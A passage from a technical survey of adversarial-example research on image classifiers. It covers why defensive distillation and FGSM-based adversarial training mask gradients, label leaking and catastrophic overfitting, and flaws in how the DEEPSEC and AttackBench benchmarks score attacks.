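An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within its limits, or because it fails to find one that exists. Defensive distillation and training on FGSM examples both sharply reduced the measured success of the early attacks, but attacks that computed or followed the gradient differently could still fool the network with small changes to the image.

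### Training at a high temperature

Engineers use distillation to copy a large network into a smaller one, by training the small network on the large one's output probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues turned this into a defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), using two networks of the same size. They divide the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

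F(x)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 5, 3 and 0 give 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01 at T = 1, but 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32 at T = 100. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record its output probabilities for every training image at the same temperature.
3. Train a second network to reproduce those probabilities, again at that temperature.
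4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

Papernot and colleagues expected the second network to generalise better, because probabilities carry more information than labels. A badly written 7 might get probabilities of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, which reflect how alike the two digits look. They also showed that raising T shrinks every entry of the Jacobian if the logits stay the same, and argued that the weights would keep the network less sensitive after T returned to 1.

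During distillation at T = 100, the softmax divides every logit by 100. Training still rewards confident predictions, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the L1 norm of the logits on digits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one, or 83 times as much. Setting T back to 1 after training removes the division but leaves the logits large.

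Suppose an ordinary network gives an image logits of 5, 3 and 0, and the distilled network gives it 500, 300 and 0. The two networks produce the same probabilities during training, but at T = 1 the distilled network gives the second class a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as 0 and the first class's as exactly 1.

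This also makes the gradient of the loss zero. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit zᵢ is Fᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. It is 1 − 1 = 0 for the correct class and 0 − 0 = 0 for every other class. Backpropagation multiplies these zeros by the derivatives of the logits, so all 784 entries of the input gradient are zero. FGSM doesn't change a pixel whose derivative is exactly zero, so it returns the original image.

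Papernot and colleagues observed the shrinkage on CIFAR-10, where 7,908 of 10,000 test images had an average gradient size below 10⁻⁴⁰ at T = 100, compared with 8 for the undistilled network. They took this as evidence that the network had become less sensitive to its input. But the label depends only on which logit is largest, and multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't affect how much a pixel must change to alter the label.

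### Success rates before and after distillation

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with JSMA on 100 images from each dataset. For each image, they targeted all nine wrong labels in turn and let the attack change at most 112 values.

| Distillation temperature | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
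| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

On digits, JSMA's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to about 0.5% at T = 100 (four successes in 900 attempts). Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points on either dataset. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, ran FGSM on all 10,000 test digits with ε = 0.3, and its success rate also fell, from 88.03% on an ordinary network to below 1.5% at T = 100.

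The original evaluation also reports a ninefold gain in robustness, based on a rise from 1.55% to 14.08% in the average share of a digit's pixels that JSMA had to change. JSMA could change at most 112 pixels, or 14.29% of the image. If the average counts each failed attempt as 112 changed pixels, it would be near 14% whenever nearly every attempt failed, however close the nearest adversarial examples were.

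Carlini and Wagner then ran their three attacks, which search for a small change to the image using an objective computed from the logits. All three succeeded on every image. The table gives the average distances for randomly chosen targets, on ordinary networks and on networks distilled at T = 100.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
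| CW-L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| CW-L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CW-L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That fits the digits, where the distances grew by 13 to 25%, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L∞ distances grew by about 80%. This could be a modest real gain, or the attack's upper bounds on the smallest change that fools the network may be looser for the distilled network. In either case, an L∞ distance of 0.023 means that no pixel value changes by more than about six of the 255 levels in an image file.

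Carlini and Wagner also trained digit networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. As in the original study, JSMA's success fell rapidly as the temperature rose, but the average distance to the adversarial examples found by CW-L2 had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature. Raising the temperature therefore made JSMA less effective without visibly moving the adversarial examples further away.

### Why each attack failed

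JSMA on softmax outputs fails because of rounding. The pixels' derivatives keep their order when the target probability F_t is tiny, but once F_t rounds to zero, all the derivatives are zero, so no pair of pixels has the positive target derivative that the saliency map requires. According to Carlini and Wagner, the original tests of distillation used this softmax version, although the researchers who ran them had introduced JSMA with logits.

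The repair is to divide the logits by T before applying the softmax. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, did this, and also scored pixels by α − β instead of −αβ and searched one pixel at a time. The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits at T = 100, changing 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. They warn that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. Still, the results make it unlikely that distillation improves robustness as much as the original figures suggested.

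They also found that the single-pixel search did not reduce accuracy, as expected with softmax outputs, where the best pair is the two best single pixels.

JSMA on logits fails for a different reason, since logits don't vanish. Carlini and Wagner argue that it fails because the saliency map weights all rival classes equally, so the attack can reject a useful pixel that also raises the logit of a class with no chance of being predicted. They argue that distillation worsens this fault by making the logits larger.

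The larger size of the logits alone can't explain the failure, however. If every logit were 100 times larger, α and β would each be 100 times larger and every score 10,000 times larger. The ranking of the pairs and the signs of α and β would stay the same, so the attack would change the same pixels. The distilled network's logits must also differ in their pattern, perhaps by varying more among the improbable classes.

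Dividing the logits by T should fully repair FGSM, because it restores the gradient. Carlini and Wagner write that distillation remains effective against FGSM even then, and that they cannot explain why. They cite Papernot and McDaniel for the result, but Papernot and McDaniel describe no such rescaling, so the evidence that FGSM still fails is thin.

*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (Katzir and Elovici, 2019) offers an explanation for why FGSM fails without rescaling. In an untargeted attack, the loss uses the correct label, and its gradient vanishes as shown above. In a targeted attack, the loss uses a label t whose probability is near zero. Its derivative is then about 0 − 1 = −1 with respect to z_t and about 1 − 0 = 1 with respect to the correct class's logit, and neither vanishes however large the logits become.

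The test used a network that was distilled at T = 30 and distinguished only two digits. Targeted FGSM fooled it and untargeted FGSM mostly did not, even though with two classes both attacks aim for the same label. The evidence is a set of logit plots, without success rates.

This account conflicts with Carlini and Wagner's, because their FGSM was also targeted and they report that its gradients were almost always zero. The software may explain the difference, since a program that computes F_t, rounds it to zero and then takes the logarithm loses the gradient, while one that computes the loss directly from the logits keeps the values of 1 and −1. Katzir and Elovici's account also does not explain the failure after rescaling, because dividing by T restores the untargeted gradient too.

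Katzir and Elovici also argue that no defence can block targeted attacks without destroying the network's ability to learn, since both rely on the same large loss gradient. Both do rely on a large derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. But an attack also requires the logits to respond strongly to small changes in the pixels, and a network could in principle learn from its training images without being that sensitive.

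### Adversarial examples from an undistilled network

A distilled network can be tested without using its gradients. In their study of black-box attacks, Papernot and colleagues attacked networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they computed it on the distilled network, but succeeded at every temperature when they computed it on an undistilled substitute and gave the resulting images to the distilled network. Adversarial examples therefore existed close to the original images, but the distilled network's gradients did not lead to them, which is what gradient masking means.

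Carlini and Wagner ran a similar test with high-confidence adversarial examples, in which the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ. Nearly all such examples transferred between two ordinary digit networks once κ reached about 20. Achieving the same transfer rate from an ordinary network to a distilled one took a κ of 40, so the distilled network was somewhat harder to fool this way but far from immune. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), by the defence's inventors, acknowledged that attackers could evade it and proposed a variant.

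### Training on FGSM examples

Because FGSM takes a single step, researchers can use it to make new adversarial examples throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with the combined loss

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

Adversarial training recomputes the attack with the current weights as training goes on. With ε = 0.25, it reduced the network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on ordinary digits averaged 0.78% over five runs, compared with 1.14% for a network of the same size without adversarial training. When the attack succeeded, though, the network gave its wrong label an average probability of 81.4%.

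Training with random noise did not have the same effect. The error rate under FGSM was 86.2% after training with a random change of +ε or −ε to each pixel, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn uniformly from between those limits. The network evidently had to train on changes in the harmful directions.

Goodfellow and colleagues also swapped adversarial examples between networks. Those made on the original network caused 19.6% error on the new one. This result is reassuring because the examples don't depend on the new network's gradients, so masking would not have protected against them. But the examples were all made in a single step, so the test doesn't show what a search with many steps would find.

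The training loss covers only one attacked version of each image. Without clipping, FGSM moves a digit to one of the 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) corners of the region allowed by ε. A network can achieve a low loss by becoming robust over the whole region, or by having a gradient that leads FGSM to a harmless corner.

A made-up example with one pixel and ε = 0.1 shows how an iterative attack can succeed where FGSM fails. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at the original value, rises to 2.5 when the pixel is 0.04 brighter, and falls to 0.05 when it is 0.1 brighter. The gradient at the start is positive, so FGSM brightens the pixel by the full 0.1 and lowers the loss to 0.05. An iterative attack reaches the peak in two steps of 0.02, and at a loss of 2.5 a network with ten classes must give a wrong label. Zhang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained digit network and found that FGSM succeeded on 15%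 of its images, while iterative gradient sign succeeded on all of them. The network's loss may have followed a similar pattern.

Tramèr and colleagues describe this problem in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). They argue that training on single-step examples has at least two very different optimal solutions when the network is flexible enough to fit many functions. In one, no nearby image has a high loss. In the other, which they call degenerate, the attack's linear approximation of the loss is so inaccurate that it produces poor adversarial examples.

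They found evidence of the second. Single-step attacks on their adversarially trained networks produced images that even undefended networks classified easily. If the training had only made the networks robust, those images should still have fooled an undefended network. Goodfellow and colleagues' results hint at the same thing. FGSM images made on their adversarially trained network caused only 40.9% error on the original network, compared with 89.4% for images made on the original. This is weaker evidence, since adversarial examples usually lose some of their effect when used on another network.

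The masking can develop gradually. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) compared how much FGSM and PGD, a close relative of the iterative gradient sign method, raised the loss during training. Early in single-step training, the two attacks raised it by about the same amount. Later, PGD raised it far more than FGSM at ε = 8/255, because the loss had become sharply curved around the training images. With PGD training, the difference stayed small throughout.

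### Label leaking

Training on FGSM examples can make attacked images easier to classify than ordinary ones. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found this on ImageNet and named it label leaking in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Their network labelled 76.6% of ordinary photographs correctly and 86.2 to 88.7% of attacked ones, depending on ε. A network trained without label leaking had 77.3% accuracy on ordinary photographs and 72.0 to 73.4% on attacked ones.

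FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, so the step contains information about that label. For example, with the logistic regression classifier for 3s and 7s, FGSM adds one fixed pattern to every 3 and its negative to every 7. A flexible network trained on such images could ignore the digit and classify the pattern. Kurakin and colleagues believe that something similar happened on ImageNet, because one-step methods that use the correct label make simple, predictable changes. They therefore advise against measuring robustness with FGSM and recommend one-step attacks that don't use the correct label.

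*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) casts doubt on this as the full explanation, because it reports label leaking even when the attack doesn't use the true labels. It also found that moving an image in the FGSM direction slightly lowered the loss over a range of small ε. An attack that lowers the loss helps the classifier even if the network hasn't learned to recognise a pattern.

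*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) recounts that when Kurakin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on one-step adversarial examples, the networks became resistant to other one-step attacks but no more resistant to iterative ones.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A network can also lose its robustness suddenly during FGSM training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) identified this failure, now called catastrophic overfitting, in *Fast is better than free*. Partway through training, the network's accuracy under iterative attacks collapses to near zero while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. According to *SORA* (2026), *Fast is better than free* showed that starting the FGSM step from a random point near the image can prevent the collapse.

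Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined one such collapse closely. Pan trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM examples at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, or pass through the training data. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches:

| Measure | Before the collapse | 100 batches later |
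|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. After the collapse, the direction in which FGSM moved the images no longer resembled the stronger attack's. The network was in effect training on harmless images, which explains why its ordinary accuracy improved.

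Some iterative attacks were also too weak to reveal the change. When Pan used PGD with three steps of 2/255, accuracy under attack appeared to rise to 86%. Pan attributes this result to gradient masking, which makes the first few steps of an attack unreliable. Three steps can also move a pixel by at most 6/255, less than the 8/255 allowed, but the shorter distance is probably not the main reason for the high accuracy.

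### Explanations and cures from 2025 and 2026

Recent work explains the collapse in terms of the training images, the patterns the network learns, or its weights. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) focuses on the images and reports that a few "abnormal" adversarial examples, whose loss goes down after the FGSM step, appear before the collapse. The same reversal accompanied label leaking. The work proposes a penalty that discourages such examples and reports that it eliminates catastrophic overfitting with little extra computation.

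*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network trained on tampered data give a particular label. In this account, the network learns to respond to a trigger in the FGSM changes and relies less on the image. The explanation resembles Kurakin and colleagues' account of label leaking, and the suggested fixes push the network back towards using features of the image.

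During training, Pan kept a moving average of the weights that favoured recent values. The network with these averaged weights still had 44 to 46% accuracy under PGD while the one with the current weights collapsed. Pan then measured the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along this line, but robustness fell by 69 to 77%. Because the training loss is nearly the same at both ends, minimising it does almost nothing to reverse the change.

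The three explanations are compatible. Pan also suggests, without proving it, that larger gaps between the logits could flatten the loss and stall attacks that take few steps. That would be a milder form of what happens in a distilled network.

Pan counters collapse by resetting the weights to their moving average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value so far. The drop never exceeded 6.5 points in healthy runs and was at least 9.6 at the start of each collapse. In one run, a threshold of 8 points gave a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. A threshold of 10 delayed the reset by one epoch, by which time the average was already damaged, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

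The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there as well. Pan therefore combines the reset with a training loss that also penalises differences between the logits for an image and its attacked version. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% |
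| FGSM with random starts | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% |
| LIET, a recent single-step method | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% |
| Pan's method | 50.45 ± 0.20% | 27.15 ± 0.04% |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 21.44 ± 0.23% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero because the protocol keeps the weights that did best under PGD during training, which probably date from before the collapse. The large spread for random starts suggests that they don't reliably prevent the problem. The penalty on abnormal examples has a similar weakness. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, one version averaged 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65 points. At least some of its runs must therefore have failed badly.

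Pan's method takes 1.05 hours per run, compared with about two hours for PGD training, and nearly matches or slightly exceeds the best PGD result. But it beats LIET by only about half a percentage point. Much of its advantage over plain PGD training may also have little to do with catastrophic overfitting, since weight averaging alone adds about six points to PGD on CIFAR-10.

The evidence for the reset is also limited. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without it, and none of four collapsed with it. But the reset was triggered in only one of those last four runs, and never on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

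### How to tell a failed attack from a robust network

The most direct check is to look at the gradients. In a distilled network, most of them round to zero, which a researcher can see before running any attack. After catastrophic overfitting, the gradients are nonzero but point in a direction that doesn't help the attack, so the researcher has to compare them with the direction taken by an attack with more steps.

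Ten-step PGD reveals catastrophic overfitting, but running more steps doesn't necessarily expose the weakness of a distilled network. Katzir and Elovici found that untargeted iterative gradient sign failed on their distilled network, just as FGSM did. Repeating a step of zero leaves the image unchanged. Attacking a distilled network requires a different calculation, such as an objective built on the logits or a softmax with the logits divided by T. The number of steps also matters, as the three-step PGD result shows.

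If a network classifies attacked images more accurately than ordinary ones, the attack is making bad changes, since an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. An attack that may use any change up to size ε should not succeed less often as ε increases, because the smaller changes are still available. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so an attack that still fails on most images is missing adversarial examples that must exist.

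Attacks that don't use the network's own gradients provide another check. Carlini and Wagner recommend making high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network and testing them on the defended one. If they succeed, the defended network is vulnerable regardless of its gradients. Failure is less informative, because the examples may depend on details of the undefended network. AutoAttack includes a random search that needs no gradients. Pan reports that this search found no further adversarial examples on the final networks after the gradient attacks had finished, as one would expect if the gradients were not masked.

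Researchers also need to run these checks on the finished network with images not used for training or for choosing the weights. One of Pan's collapsed runs kept high accuracy under ten-step PGD on the held-out images used during training, but was no longer robust on the test images.

Carlini and Wagner advise anyone whose defence stops an attack to find out why the attack fails, and to look for an argument that it could not be adapted to succeed. JSMA failed on a distilled network because a number was too small for the computer to store, and dividing the logits by T was enough to get around this.

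## Benchmarks that rank attacks

An attack can also look weak because of a mistake in its code. Benchmarks rank many attacks by running them on the same networks. Coding mistakes matter most in benchmarks because benchmark developers often rewrite the attacks or take them from several libraries. A benchmark also reduces each attack's results to a score, and the choice of score can change the ranking.

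### Errors in DEEPSEC's code

In *DEEPSEC*, Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) set out to compare attacks and defences on a single platform. They wrote their own versions of 16 attacks, including FGSM and JSMA, and of 13 defences. On the platform's website, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, they invite users to report bugs.

*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) checked four of the attacks on MNIST and found that all four had succeeded less often than they should have.

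| Attack | Limit | Success in DEEPSEC | Success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66%, Carlini's code on the same network |
| JSMA | 10% of pixels | 76% | 95%, CleverHans code on the same network |
| Iterative gradient sign | ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100%, earlier work |
| PGD | ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100%, earlier work |

The FGSM and JSMA comparisons are the most convincing because both versions of each attack ran on the same network. The two figures of 100% come from earlier work on other networks, which may have been easier to fool.

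The 97.1% success rate that Papernot and colleagues originally reported for JSMA would have been the wrong comparison, because they let the attack change up to 14.5% of the pixels. On a digit, that cap allows 112 changed pixels, whereas a cap of 10% allows only 78. Some digits need more than 78, so even a correct program would succeed less often under the lower cap. The CleverHans code failed on 5% of attempts, compared with 24% for DEEPSEC's version.

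A public bug report describes rerunning DEEPSEC's version of JSMA and getting a success rate of 72.3%, so the 76% was not a misprint. The report also describes a test of DEEPSEC's code and the CleverHans code it builds on, using an all-black image with each digit from 0 to 9 as the target. The two produced substantially different images.

JSMA makes no random choices, so two correct programs with the same settings should whiten the same pixels. The black image starts with no white pixels, so a difference in the results cannot come from how the programs treat pixels that are already white. The test does not show where an error is, and the images would also differ if one program used logits and the other softmax outputs.

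Carlini also ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. This much variation is surprising because FGSM always produces the same result on the same network and images. Even using 1,000 new images in each run would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, so something else must have varied, perhaps the training of the network or a random step in the code.

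Ling and colleagues reported no measure of this variation for any result. If another attack's success rate varied as much as FGSM's, chance would be an unlikely explanation only for a difference of about 19 percentage points or more between two single runs. The 33-point gap between 32.7% and the 66% that Carlini's own code achieved is well above that threshold.

### What DEEPSEC's averages hide

DEEPSEC scored each defence by its average performance against all the attacks. Carlini objects that a defence should be judged by its result against the strongest attack, because an attacker can choose the one that works best. If nine attacks always fail and a tenth always succeeds, the defence has an average score of 90%, but an attacker who uses the tenth attack succeeds every time.

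The average also mixed attacks designed for different distance metrics. Carlini counted 50% L∞ attacks, 45% L2 attacks and 5% L0 attacks, which change only a few pixels. A defence that stopped every L∞ and L2 attack but no L0 attack would therefore score 95%, even though JSMA could defeat it.

Another mistake reversed the ranking of two attacks. Like targeted FGSM, LLC takes one step towards a chosen class, in this case the one to which the network assigns the lowest probability. ILLC takes many small steps towards the same class. Against a network trained on PGD examples, DEEPSEC reported a 39% success rate for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC, even though ILLC is much stronger.

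Ling and colleagues tested defences only with images that had already fooled an undefended network. Out of 1,000 attempts, LLC produced 134 such images and ILLC produced 1,000. The defended network was then fooled by about 52 of the 134 LLC images and 163 of the 1,000 ILLC images. If the other 866 LLC images count as failures, the success rates are 5.2% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC.

This way of choosing images also means that DEEPSEC never ran an attack directly on a defended network. Its results show how often adversarial examples transfer from an undefended network, which can be much less often than a direct attack would succeed. Carlini accepts the results as measurements of transfer but says that readers should otherwise disregard the tables.

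Some of the limits on perturbation size were also too large to be meaningful. On CIFAR-10, Ling and colleagues allowed L∞ changes of 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual limit. On MNIST they allowed changes of up to 0.6, and reported that an attacker was less likely to succeed at 0.6 than at 0.2. This suggests that the attacks were missing adversarial examples.

Carlini examined only four of the 16 attacks and one of the 13 defences, but found at least one significant flaw in each. Carlini also presented the critique as a poster at the conference where DEEPSEC appeared. Ling and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. The code was last changed on 21 May 2019, the month Carlini's critique appeared online, and 15 issues remained open, according to the *DEEPSEC* entry in Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

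### Taking attacks apart

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, split well-known attacks into interchangeable parts and tested every combination.

| Part | Choices |
|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner's loss, difference of logits ratio (DLR), or none |
| Saliency map | JSMA's, one derived from DeepFool, or none |
| Distance | L0, L2 or L∞ |
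| Update rule | Plain gradient steps, Adam, momentum with an adaptive step size, or steps that also move back towards the original |
| Random starting point | Yes or no |
| Carlini and Wagner's tanh formula for pixel values | Yes or no |

Adam is a standard training algorithm that adapts the step size for each value. The DLR loss divides the difference between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 therefore leaves the loss unchanged, which should help against distilled networks.

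The choices multiply to 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, 192 for each distance. Eight of these were already known. JSMA, for example, uses no loss, its own saliency map, the L0 distance and plain steps. Iterative gradient sign uses the cross-entropy loss, no saliency map, the L∞ distance and plain steps. FGSM would be a single step of that attack, but Sheatsley and colleagues did not rank it separately.

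They also changed JSMA to fit the scheme. Their version accepts any wrong label, can brighten or darken pixels, and changes one pixel at a time instead of two. Because JSMA succeeds far less often without its search over pixel pairs, the results may understate the original attack's strength.

### JSMA's saliency map as a component

On MNIST, Sheatsley and colleagues first ranked the attacks by how much they had to change the images to bring the network's accuracy below 1%. Only about a third of the L0 attacks reduced accuracy that far. JSMA did so by changing 17% of the pixels, which ranked it 30th of 192 in the results table but 32nd in the text. The best attack used the DLR loss and Adam, with no saliency map, and changed 10% of the pixels.

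Ranking attacks by a single cutoff can give odd results. DeepFool reduced accuracy sharply with very small L2 changes but never brought it below 1%, so it ranked 136th among the L2 attacks. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore also compared attacks over the whole range of change sizes. They built the curve of an imaginary best attack by taking the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each size. They then scored each attack by the area between its own curve and this one, with a smaller area indicating a better attack.

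With these areas they could compare the parts in pairs of attacks, for example to see how often an attack improved when they removed its saliency map. The evidence on JSMA's map is mixed:

- In the ranking by the 1% cutoff, Sheatsley and colleagues say that JSMA's map held it back, and that DeepFool's map or no map was almost always better.
- Under the area measure, they say that JSMA's map is likely to beat DeepFool's for L0 attacks on MNIST.
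- On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, DeepFool's map did better in 66% of pairs.
- On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, having no map beat JSMA's map in 79% of pairs, compared with about 50% on ordinary networks.

The first two findings conflict, and Sheatsley and colleagues don't explain why. It may be because they use different measures, since an attack can do well at most sizes and still need many pixels to fool the last few images. Across all distances and datasets, using no map was the better choice in 131 of the 187 statistically significant comparisons of saliency maps. JSMA's map therefore probably isn't what makes an L0 attack strong, although the evidence against it on digits is weaker than the remark about the 1% ranking suggests.

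Two other parts had clearer effects. The tanh formula, which Carlini and Wagner introduced to avoid clipping, did worse in all 86 comparisons that showed a significant difference. Random starting points were a poor choice for L0 attacks because a random start uses up most of the allowed pixels before the search begins.

The rankings often changed between settings. The ten best L2 attacks on an ordinary MNIST network had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. L0 attacks ranked similarly on most datasets, but not on CIFAR-10. JSMA's rank on digits is therefore a poor guide to its performance on photographs.

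Sheatsley and colleagues also ranked attacks by the size of the change to the input plus a penalty for computing time, and they varied the penalty's weight. The ranking of L∞ attacks stayed much the same at every weight, but the ranking of L0 attacks changed as soon as the penalty had any weight.

### How AttackBench scores an attack

Cinà and colleagues also compare each attack with a hypothetical best attack in their benchmark, AttackBench, but they construct that best attack by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any attack found.

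The imaginary attack in AttackBench sets a higher standard than the one Sheatsley and colleagues use. Suppose attack A fools one image at a distance of 1 and another at 3, and attack B does the reverse. At a distance of 1, each attack fools only one of the two images. The imaginary attack that Sheatsley and colleagues use also fools only one, because at each distance it takes all its results from a single attack. The AttackBench version fools both, because it takes the best result for each image.

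The score, called optimality, comes from the curve of the network's accuracy against the size of the change. Let ρ be the accuracy on unchanged images, and let ε₀ be the smallest distance at which the imaginary best attack has fooled the network on every image. If A is the area under an attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best attack's curve, then

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

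An attack scores 100% if it finds the smallest known change that fools the network for every image, and 0% if it never fools the network with a change of size ε₀ or less.

The same score is easier to calculate from individual images. If the attack makes the classifier mislabel an originally correctly classified image at a distance d below ε₀, that image adds ε₀ − d to the attack's total. Every other image adds zero. The attack's optimality is its total divided by the best attack's total.

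In an invented example, the network classifies four images correctly, and a large set of attacks includes A and B. The hardest image to attack needs a change of size 4, so ε₀ is 4.

| | Best known distance | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Image 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Image 3 | 3 | 4 | fails |
| Image 4 | 4 | 6 | fails |
| Total contribution | 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 | 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 5 |
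| Optimality | 100% | 67% | 83% |

Attack B fails on half the images but scores higher than attack A, because A needs a change of 4 or more on those images and they therefore add nothing to its score. The score counts each failure as if the attack had needed a change of size ε₀, whereas an average over successful changes leaves failures out.

The hardest image can affect the ranking by changing ε₀. If image 4 needs a change of 40 and both A and B fail on it, ε₀ becomes 40. A then scores 112 / 114 = 98% and B scores 77 / 114 = 68%, which reverses their order even though their results on the other three images are the same as before. An optimality of 98% is therefore compatible with noticeable differences on the easier images.

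Cinà and colleagues averaged the score over several networks to reduce the influence of any one. They used five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, some with defences and some without.

### FGSM's score and JSMA's missing one

FGSM uses a fixed ε, so Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest ε that works on each image. The search starts at ε = 1/255, doubles it until the attack succeeds, and then narrows the range. It took about 60 of the 2,000 passes through the network that AttackBench allows.

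FGSM's average optimality on the CIFAR-10 networks was 62.9%, which put it among the five worst L∞ attacks. Iterative gradient sign reached 94.6%. Even with no limit on ε, FGSM failed on 2.4% of images.

FGSM's score also depended on the network. It was 84.1% on a network with a certified defence, which comes with a proof of robustness to small enough changes, and 51.8% on a network whose defence obscures its gradients. FGSM is therefore nearly as good as slower attacks on some networks, but nobody can tell which ones without running the slower attacks too.

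AttackBench has no score for JSMA, which appears in its list of attacks but not in its L0 results. Cinà and colleagues write that they compared 20 attacks, but the list has 22. They give no reason for leaving out the two without results, JSMA and SparseFool, which is also an L0 attack.

### The same attack in different libraries

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of the 20 attacks, from six libraries and the original researchers' code. FGSM was the most consistent across implementations. On each of three CIFAR-10 networks, the versions from five libraries had identical L∞ scores.

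The running times were much less consistent. On one of those networks, FGSM took 1.1 seconds in the TorchAttacks library and between 17 and 18 seconds in the other four libraries, although all five used nearly the same number of passes. A benchmark that ranked attacks by running time could therefore place one implementation of FGSM far ahead of another.

More complicated attacks varied in quality as well. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size:

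| Attack and setting | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, L1, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% (original code) | 26% (ART library) |
| APGD, L2, ImageNet | 95.9% (AdvLib library) | 36.2% (original code) |
| APGD, L∞, ImageNet | 97% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (original code) |
| Iterative gradient attack, L2, one undefended CIFAR-10 network | 97.4% (Foolbox library) | 34.2% (ART library) |

The first difference arises because ART starts APGD from five random points by default instead of one, so the attack uses up its 2,000 passes before trying smaller changes. On ImageNet, the original code uses the cross-entropy loss, whereas AdvLib uses the DLR loss. Neither choice is a programming error in the usual sense, and even the original code can do badly with its default settings.

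Cinà and colleagues also found that one library's version of DeepFool stops with an error on certain labels and that another library's L0 attack crashes partway through. A poor default setting is harder to notice than these bugs, because the attack runs to the end and returns a plausible success rate.

Another common fault is to return the last image the attack tried instead of the best one. AttackBench avoids this by monitoring every pass through the network and saving the closest adversarial example. Its scores therefore describe the best result an attack found, which is sometimes better than the one the library returns to a user.

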